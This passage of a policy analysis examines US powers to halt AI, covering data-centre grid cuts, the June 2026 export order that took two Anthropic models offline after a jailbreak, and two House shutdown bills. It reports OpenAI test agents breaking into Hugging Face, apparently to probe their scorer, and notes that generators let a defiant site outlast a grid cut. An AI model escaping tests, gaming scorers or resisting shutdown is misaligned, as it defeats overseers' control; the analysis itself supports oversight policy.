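Other parts of the country have found it harder to single out data centres. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia, considered ordering power cuts aimed at them. Bloomberg Government's *PJM Tackling Data Center Demand Requires Federal, State Juggling* reports that it dropped the idea because cutting off particular kinds of retail customer risked intruding on the states' authority. PJM now plans to give states the information they need to set their own priorities. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* explains that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees connections to the grid, but the states regulate end customers, including data centres.

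Texas mostly avoids this conflict because its grid is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. Even there, industry groups have argued that ERCOT has no authority over retail users (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*).

Some operators rely on consent instead. Texas is creating a way to connect large users who agree to let ERCOT reduce their supply, Utility Dive reports. State legislators from across PJM's region have proposed requiring data centres that join its grid to accept interruptible service, but technology companies have resisted.

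### Federal emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the federal government override the normal arrangements for supplying electricity in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* traces the power to 1935 and notes that Congress moved it to the Department of Energy in 1977. The Secretary of Energy may order temporary connections and "such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" as the emergency requires. The research service reads this as broad discretion to require almost any temporary change to how the electricity system runs.

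The department used this power on data centres in January 2026, during Winter Storm Fern. Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) records that an order of 24 January authorised ERCOT to make data centres and other large customers run their backup generators, but only as a last resort, just before or during the highest level of grid emergency. The order expired after three days. On 26 January the department gave PJM the same authority until the end of the month. Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-07* gave it to the utility Duke Energy.

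*Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026) called the approach novel and warned that it put nearby residents at risk from diesel fumes. A more basic limitation for halting AI is that data centres could comply fully with the orders without switching off any chips. The orders required them to generate their own electricity so that other customers could use what was on the grid.

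### Batteries, flywheels and diesel

Data centres have backup power because their owners cannot tolerate even a brief interruption. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, explains how the equipment takes over:

1. Sensors detect that the grid's voltage has moved outside the range the computers can tolerate.
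2. A battery system takes over the supply almost instantly. Some sites have one large system for each group of racks, serving 2 to 5 MW, and others have a small battery in every rack.
3. If the grid does not recover, a diesel generator starts while the batteries carry the load. Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries to bridge the gap.
4. Once the grid is stable, the site reconnects. Battery systems usually do this automatically, but staff often have to reconnect a flywheel system by hand.

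The batteries last only a short time, but the generators can run for as long as they have fuel. To stop such a site against its owner's wishes, a government would have to cut the grid connection and also block fuel deliveries or send people inside. A co-operative owner can switch off the computers without a power cut. Cutting grid electricity is therefore least effective against an operator who refuses to stop, which is when a government would most need it.

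Miners were more vulnerable because they seldom pay for large backup systems; an outage costs them only the coins they would have earned. This difference from AI computing makes Sichuan a less encouraging precedent than it appears.

Some AI sites will not depend on the grid. The wider development around Crusoe's Texas data centres includes 933 MW of gas turbines, now under construction, that will have no grid connection. White & Case suggests that the 30-minute rule could encourage more developers to build sites that run independently of the grid. The rule is intended to make data centres easier to disconnect, but it may put some of them beyond the grid operator's control.

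### When 1,500 megawatts disappear

A grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment. If a large user suddenly disconnects, generators briefly produce too much electricity, which raises the grid's voltage and pushes its frequency above the normal 60 hertz (cycles per second). Grid operators have long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but NERC notes that they have not had to plan for losing so much demand at once.

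On 10 July 2024, at about 7 p.m., a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed in Virginia. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, which caused six dips in voltage within 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres that had been switched to backup power by their own protective systems rather than disconnected by a utility.

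Most of the loss, about 1,260 MW, came at the third voltage dip and lasted for hours. Many of the data centres were set to disconnect from the grid after three disturbances within a minute and stay off until someone reconnected them by hand. The grid's frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz and settled within about four minutes, but voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was raising it. The grid coped, but NERC warned that larger losses could be dangerous.

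A larger loss came two years later, on 22 July 2026, when a line failed in Northern Virginia and 2,970 MW of data centre demand moved to backup power. That raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centres to disconnect from the grid. In all, the grid lost about 3,800 MW of demand, the largest such event PJM has experienced. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the system back within limits in nine minutes.

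These events suggest that a grid could withstand the sudden disconnection of one very large AI site. The biggest site draws about 1,000 MW, less than the loss in 2024. Cutting off many sites in one area at once would be riskier, and the second wave in 2026 shows how one group's disconnection can trigger others. A government could reduce the danger by disconnecting sites in stages, as Texas's 30-minute limit allows, and still finish within hours. It would also have to restart them in stages, because NERC warns that a large block of demand returning at once can unbalance the grid too.

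Regulators are now trying to stop data centres from disconnecting from the grid unexpectedly. Texas rules that took effect on 1 August 2026 require them to stay connected through brief disturbances. FERC has ordered NERC to propose by the end of the year the first mandatory standards for computing sites, although PJM expects the requirements to stay connected through disturbances to follow in 2027. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, argues that data centres should disconnect only when an operator asks them to and somebody pays for it.

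NERC's draft criteria would cover sites drawing 20 MW or more, far below Texas's 75 MW threshold, and planners are already asking for details of the sites' protective equipment. This could produce a national list of large computing sites that includes how each behaves when it loses grid power. Sichuan's officials needed a similar list, of the mines and their suppliers, before they could act.

### Could these powers serve another purpose?

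American powers to cut customers' electricity exist to keep the grid reliable. In Texas, ERCOT may order cuts only when the grid is in or near an emergency, whatever a customer's computers are doing. Texas law would therefore be of little help if a dangerous AI system were running while electricity was plentiful.

Section 202(c) is vaguer. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* bases the January emergency on a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, a shortage of generating facilities and "other causes". Government lawyers could argue that a runaway AI system is one of these other causes, but courts would have good reason to reject that, because everything else on the list concerns the supply of electricity. The section also refers to generating and delivering power rather than withholding it from a customer. The argument would be stronger if the AI system were attacking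 the grid, or if the country were at war, which the Act names as a separate ground.

The Department of Energy has already stretched section 202(c) by using it to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open, although state and federal regulators had decided that the grid did not need it. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, calls the original order unprecedented in several ways and describes the lawsuits over it. The department's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* lists a further order that keeps the plant available until February 2027. If courts accept such a loose reading of "emergency", the next administration will find it easier to defend an order against data centres. Even so, keeping a power plant running is much closer to the section's purpose than shutting down a customer because of its software.

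A legislature could remove the doubt by adding a new purpose to the law. A state could also attach conditions when it approves a connection, which is when a developer most needs its co-operation. In August 2026 Governor Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the Texas grid. He threatened to deny access to projects that did not disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). Only some of these disclosures relate to reliability. White & Case notes that the governor's letter did not itself change the law, and the audit does not cover sites that are already connected.

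Cities could write a similar condition into their own approvals. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, recommends a binding clause in *Retain the Right to Curb or Shut Down Energy During Citywide Emergencies*. The clause would let a city cut a data centre's power to protect residents' supply, for example in a heatwave. It could also name other emergencies, but it would have to cover the site's own generators to stop the computers.

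## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, two of the world's most capable AI models. Within hours Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer, including Americans.

The order took two Anthropic models offline but did not stop a sector, a data centre or a training run. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online, as did its competitors' models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

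### From a phone call to a worldwide cut-off

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems. The dates and times below come mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its later post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The number of organisations cleared on 26 June comes from Quartz (2026).

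| Date and time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon warns officials that its researchers have bypassed safeguards on the new model |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials reportedly give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
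| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable |
| 26 June | The department clears roughly 100 companies and federal agencies to use Mythos |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable returns for users worldwide |

A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials set the 90-minute deadline by telephone at 1 p.m., citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The letter arrived almost three hours after that deadline had passed. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic needed roughly four and a half hours to carry it out. About a day passed between Amazon's warning and the cut-off, and officials spent most of it deciding what to do and trying persuasion first.

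Anthropic refused the request but obeyed the order, while publicly disagreeing with it. The letter included threats of criminal and civil penalties. Complying was also technically simple for a model served over the internet, and anyone with an account could see that the models were gone.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Export law regulates what reaches foreigners, so it gave the Commerce Department no obvious way to stop Americans from using a model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence for transfers to any destination or to any "foreign person". That term covers organisations incorporated abroad and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

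Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people open an account with an email address and can disguise their location with a VPN. Knowing where users were would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could be sure of complying only by cutting off everyone.

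According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that account is right, the nationality rule was intended as a legal route to a general shutdown.

A similar order may be less effective at taking a model offline next time. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which of their staff are foreign nationals and which of their systems call a frontier model. If AI developers learn to sort users by nationality, a similar order would leave the model running for Americans, which would do little to contain a model that is dangerous regardless of who uses it.

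However, the order also affected the companies that resold the models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Fable through their cloud services, and Anthropic had to restore access there separately after the controls ended. The government apparently did not need to send each company its own order.

### The "is informed" letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, normally publishes rules stating which goods and technologies need a licence. BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement binds the company immediately, without a draft rule or public comment. The FAA's emergency directives also bind each airline on receipt, but the FAA publishes them afterwards, whereas BIS can keep its letters private. The public saw this one only because Bloomberg obtained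 a copy.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular customers and often preceded public rules, while the Anthropic letter covered every foreigner in the world.

Few officials have to agree to such a letter. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told members of Congress that it does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. In this case Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction.

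Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be used for military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so Anthropic had little prospect of getting a licence.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Lutnick used a rule about a few countries to restrict people from every foreign country, and notes that he did not explain what military intelligence work the models would assist. There was a fair reason for a broad order, since a Chinese agency could easily have evaded a narrower one by opening an account through a friendly country. But the rule allows BIS to require a licence for "specific exports", and it is hard to read those words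 as covering every foreign user of a public service.

The second provision comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before, according to the Miami Herald. The text, reprinted by FindLaw, lets the department quickly impose temporary controls, for instance by telling a company that it needs a licence. These controls can apply only to technologies that the government has identified through a process that involves several agencies and a public comment period.

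On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). If it had not followed the process, the Act probably did not authorise the control, however urgent the danger.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

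Both provisions apply only to exports and similar transfers. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country (a "deemed export"). Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in speech or writing.

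Someone in Toronto who uses Fable receives only its answers, not its weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay therefore says it is "a considerable stretch" to call this a release. It adds that BIS stated in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release, and that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

The government had at least three possible replies. One was that the weights are themselves technology. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit the regulations best, but controlling them would affect only the foreign employees at Anthropic who handle them, not customers. It might also keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

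Another argument is that the model's answers are technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This argument avoids the difficulty about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item, and most answers contain no such information. Rozenshtein explains that to justify blocking every answer, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones.

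The government could also point to distillation, in which a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of this. If enough answers can reproduce a model's abilities, access to the answers starts to resemble access to the model. The essay's counterargument is an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that computers run, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports.

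In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. This also suggests that existing law did not cover remote use, since the bill would otherwise be largely unnecessary. Legislators sometimes pass a law merely to remove doubt, but the same kind of evidence counted against Roosevelt's reading of the 1917 Act in 1933.

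Another argument against the order relies on the regulations' exemption for widely published software, which the essay suggests Anthropic might use. That would be hard to reconcile with the company's best defence, that users never received the model, because a model they never received can hardly have been published to them. A better argument is that the model's answers are "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from restriction. The essay treats export control law as having no such protection. But the emerging-technology provision that Lutnick cited bars controls on anything described in the same part of the sanctions law, so the argument may be stronger than the essay suggests.

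Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible, but he wrote that the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Now that the text is available, the order looks defensible as applied to staff who handled the weights and probably unlawful as applied to ordinary users.

No court has settled the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable, sued the government in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order. Legion claims that the department exceeded both export control and sanctions law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic was more conciliatory, and its spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports.

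Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process". The halt lasted less than three weeks, so the government never had to defend its reading of the law before a judge and could use the same reading again.

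### How serious was the bypass?

The government and Anthropic agreed that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards, but the two sides disagreed about how much it mattered.

Amazon was a credible witness because it is a major investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from harming it. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and at least five other companies also contacted officials. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports him as saying that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only when Amodei refused. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), another official said Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible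 and released the model anyway.

Anthropic replied that every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses and that it had said so when it released Fable. It called this bypass narrow, meaning it unlocked one kind of behaviour rather than dangerous abilities in general. The company later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Fable had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

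Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter supporting its position, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the findings.

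Anthropic had a stake in the result of its own tests, but it named the models it compared, some of them made by competitors, and the government published nothing to contradict the result. An official said the government had also run tests, but it did not release them. On the public evidence, the bypass gave attackers little or nothing they could not already get elsewhere.

That does not fully answer the government's concern. Fable contains the same model as Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. An official who saw a small failure in the safeguards might reasonably worry about a larger one, even if the first had done no harm. That worry would also explain why the government left other models alone. An administration official told Axios that none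 reached the level of Mythos.

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a choice between restricting models only when they add to what an adversary can already do and restricting any model that has a dangerous ability. The first test keeps restrictions rare, and Anthropic's defence relies on it. The second is easier to apply and allows earlier action, which matters because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, but it could cover almost every frontier model. Hoefer notes that the government already tests such models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but has no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

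The lack of a standard made it hard to rule out other motives. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, though Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute. A single source also reported that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this concern with the company.

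Accounts also differ on whether the government approved the launch. Anthropic said it had received explicit approval to release Fable, while a source close to the company told Axios only that the government had been notified and did not object. Either way, officials had several chances to stop the release before hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, when doing so would have been much less disruptive.

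### A new safeguard, government tests and approved users first

Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence but kept the requirement in force "until further notice". The four House members asked what criteria he would use to lift it and who would decide. In practice, Anthropic and several agencies negotiated the conditions while the models were offline.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and argued, according to a US official, that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the National Security Agency tested its changes and judged them inadequate, so Anthropic made more. Tom Brown, a co-founder with the technical knowledge to go through the model's behaviour line by line, played a large part in the talks. Agency heads then gave their approval one after another.

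The main repair was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable's users see a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. It also blocks more harmless programming work than the earlier safeguards did. Anthropic added that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the view that the old safeguards were weak enough to justify an emergency order.

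On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, to return for organisations named in an annex to his letter, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable remained barred. Restoring Mythos first makes sense if the government trusted users it had approved more than it trusted safeguards against anonymous ones. US airspace reopened in a similar way in 2001, when officials let selected flights resume before the rest.

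Four days later, Lutnick withdrew all the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he attributed the decision to BIS's assessment of the remaining risk that the models would be diverted. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models, warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply computing power for its tests. Some of these commitments continued earlier work, and none was a published legal requirement that another developer could consult.

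Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored low on the first measure. A shared scale could shorten the next dispute. Someone would still have to assign the scores, though, whereas a stock exchange can read its trigger directly from an index.

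The halt hurt companies that depended on Fable. Legion said the halt had sidelined engineers and threatened the firm's survival. Many other customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or to a competitor, so the halt probably did far less damage than stopping every frontier model at once would have. The R Street Institute expects longer-lasting damage abroad, because foreign governments learned that Washington could cut off American AI without giving a reason.

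The effects also spread to OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. On the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release. An executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out compulsory licensing of frontier models, but less than two weeks later a person familiar with the Anthropic letter described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

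## Proposed legal powers to order an AI shutdown

The June 2026 order relied on an export law written for other purposes. Congress has never passed a law on stopping AI systems, as Perez notes, and state AI laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks. On 23 July 2026, US House members introduced two bills that would create an explicit federal power to order a shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9917, comes from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9925, comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It is a broad bill on frontier AI, and section 8 covers emergency orders.

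### The two House bills

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence | Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with a new Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" that has already happened | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Firms | Those offering others a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop, with at least $500 million in revenue from it the year before | Any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations |
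| Training | Not mentioned | Covered |
| Internal use | Unclear | Covered |
| Duration | No limit | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Review | The Secretary reconsiders on request; the D.C. Circuit can review the order | A hearing within the department; courts mostly have to wait for a final order |
| Penalties for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day; for wilful violations, fines and up to ten years in prison |
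| Working means of shutdown | Required | Not expressly required |
| Checks on compliance | Audit, telemetry, inspection or other forensic review | No procedure |

The bills differ most in their triggers. Under the Kill Switch Act, a covered incident can be any of four events outside testing. One is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The other three require no harm: interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from monitoring, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This is a low threshold, but the Secretary can act only after one of these events, so a warning sign in a laboratory test would not be enough.

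The FRONTIER Act allows an order before anything has gone wrong, but only to prevent a very large harm. The Secretary must find a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: providing help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The risk must be "present or impending", but the bill sets no minimum probability for the harm.

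The firms and systems covered also differ. The Kill Switch Act defines a covered system by its development cost, but a covered company must offer "such technology" to others. A company that sells one large model may therefore be covered for another that it uses only internally, while a developer that sells nothing would not be covered. Every action the bill lists concerns a running system, so the department could make only a weak argument that its power to order "proportionate" action extends to suspending a training run.

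The revenue test has a worse flaw. Read literally, it counts only what a company earned from a particular system in the previous calendar year, so a model released in June 2026 would have no 2025 revenue to count. The newest models, which are likely to be the most capable, could therefore be exempt. A court would probably consider a company's large models together, and the Secretary must update the definitions every year, but Congress could remove the doubt with a few words.

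Only the Kill Switch Act would require companies to prepare for a shutdown. They would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut a system down completely. Perez points to a precedent from 1893, when Congress required railways to fit continuous brakes so that the driver could control a train's speed. When writing the rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving a dependent service to a backup or an earlier version. The bill does not require regular drills, which US stock exchanges use to find faults in their own procedures.

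On the other hand, an order under the FRONTIER Act would reach more of the companies involved. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who knows of the order and takes part in the prohibited activity, which would include a cloud company that resells the model. By default, it would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

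Neither bill provides for a sector-wide halt. The FRONTIER Act requires each order to name a developer and its models, so stopping every frontier model would take a separate order, with its own justification, for each developer. The Kill Switch Act is narrower, because only the company that had the incident can receive an order. Under such a rule, the FAA could have grounded American Airlines' DC-10s after the 1979 Chicago crash but not those of the other seven US airlines.

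The fines may also be too small. A penalty of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earns more revenue than that from a model would lose less by paying the fine than by obeying the order. The Kill Switch Act lets the department ask the Attorney General to sue for a court order forcing the company to comply, but that takes time. The FRONTIER Act's prison terms are probably a stronger deterrent. Bankers also faced up to ten years in prison under Roosevelt's 1933 proclamation.

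### How an order would end

The FRONTIER Act sets out a restart process in unusual detail. The Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets a chance to respond or fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip that step if the danger is too close to allow it. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

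Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the risk. The Secretary must withdraw the order once the developer meets the criteria or the danger passes, and must answer a developer's request for withdrawal within 14 days. When the 737 MAX was grounded in March 2019, nobody could tell the airlines what they had to do to get the order lifted.

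The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date and no conditions for restarting. This is a serious omission, because an emergency with no end date remained in force for more than four decades after the bank closure of 1933. A company may ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request does not suspend the order, and it counts as refused if the Secretary does not reply within five days. The company can also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

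### Would either bill have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in a test of how well the company's models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards reduced. The agents in the test had set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. An outside investigation cited by Perez concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's automated scorer worked. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, two days before both bills were introduced.

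The Kill Switch Act might well not have allowed a shutdown order, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". That exclusion was already in a draft dated 13 July, before OpenAI's disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. It also says the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. This second obstacle is less serious, because only one of the two models involved was unreleased and the bill can be read to cover internal models too.

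The testing exclusion is harder to overcome. Homeland Security could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that agents attacking a real company over the internet were no longer in one. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, so OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was part of a structured test. The department would have had the stronger argument, but nobody should have to settle the question during an emergency. Congress could fix this by exempting a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

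The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk does not exclude testing, and the emergency power covers development and internal use. The agents' conduct is also of the kind the bill describes, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evaded their developer's control. However, the harm may be too small for the government to use the power. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, argues that a developer would have to report an escape from a test environment even if it did no damage, but that the government could act only on large events.

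That may be too pessimistic, because the legal test concerns what could happen next. The Secretary could have argued that hundreds of agents able to break into one company together might soon attack a hospital network or a bank. A provisional order needs only a preliminary judgement, so the Secretary could probably have used the bill to issue a limited one, such as a ban on further tests of that kind until OpenAI had secured its test environment. A final order would have been harder to defend, because the Secretary would have had to show adequate evidence at the hearing of a catastrophe on the scale the bill requires, and the agents had apparently been trying to understand a scoring program.

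Neither bill would have helped much during the first four days, when nobody knew whose agents they were. The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire independent verifiers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office states that a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Both deadlines are too long for a halt that has to happen within hours. A duty to tell one government office immediately when agents escape would be an easy improvement to either bill.

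### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had left committee by the start of December 2026. The Kill Switch Act had 12 cosponsors by 19 October, two of them Republicans, according to PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in January, when all unfinished bills lapse.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two committees. As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that the revised text had not been published.

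If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act unchanged, they would conflict. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly mentioned section 8. The Kill Switch Act does not mention it, but one added sentence would resolve the conflict.

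The Senate has separate proposals. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a planned Republican bill that would require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. Senators from both parties expected no progress on any AI bill, and the Democrat Mark Warner said that Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

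### Blocking dangerous training before it finishes

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticises the FRONTIER Act for letting developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. The government could halt the model after its release, but the developer would first weigh the risks and benefits itself, with a strong commercial reason to go ahead.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government intervene earlier. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would allow the government to block risky training. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

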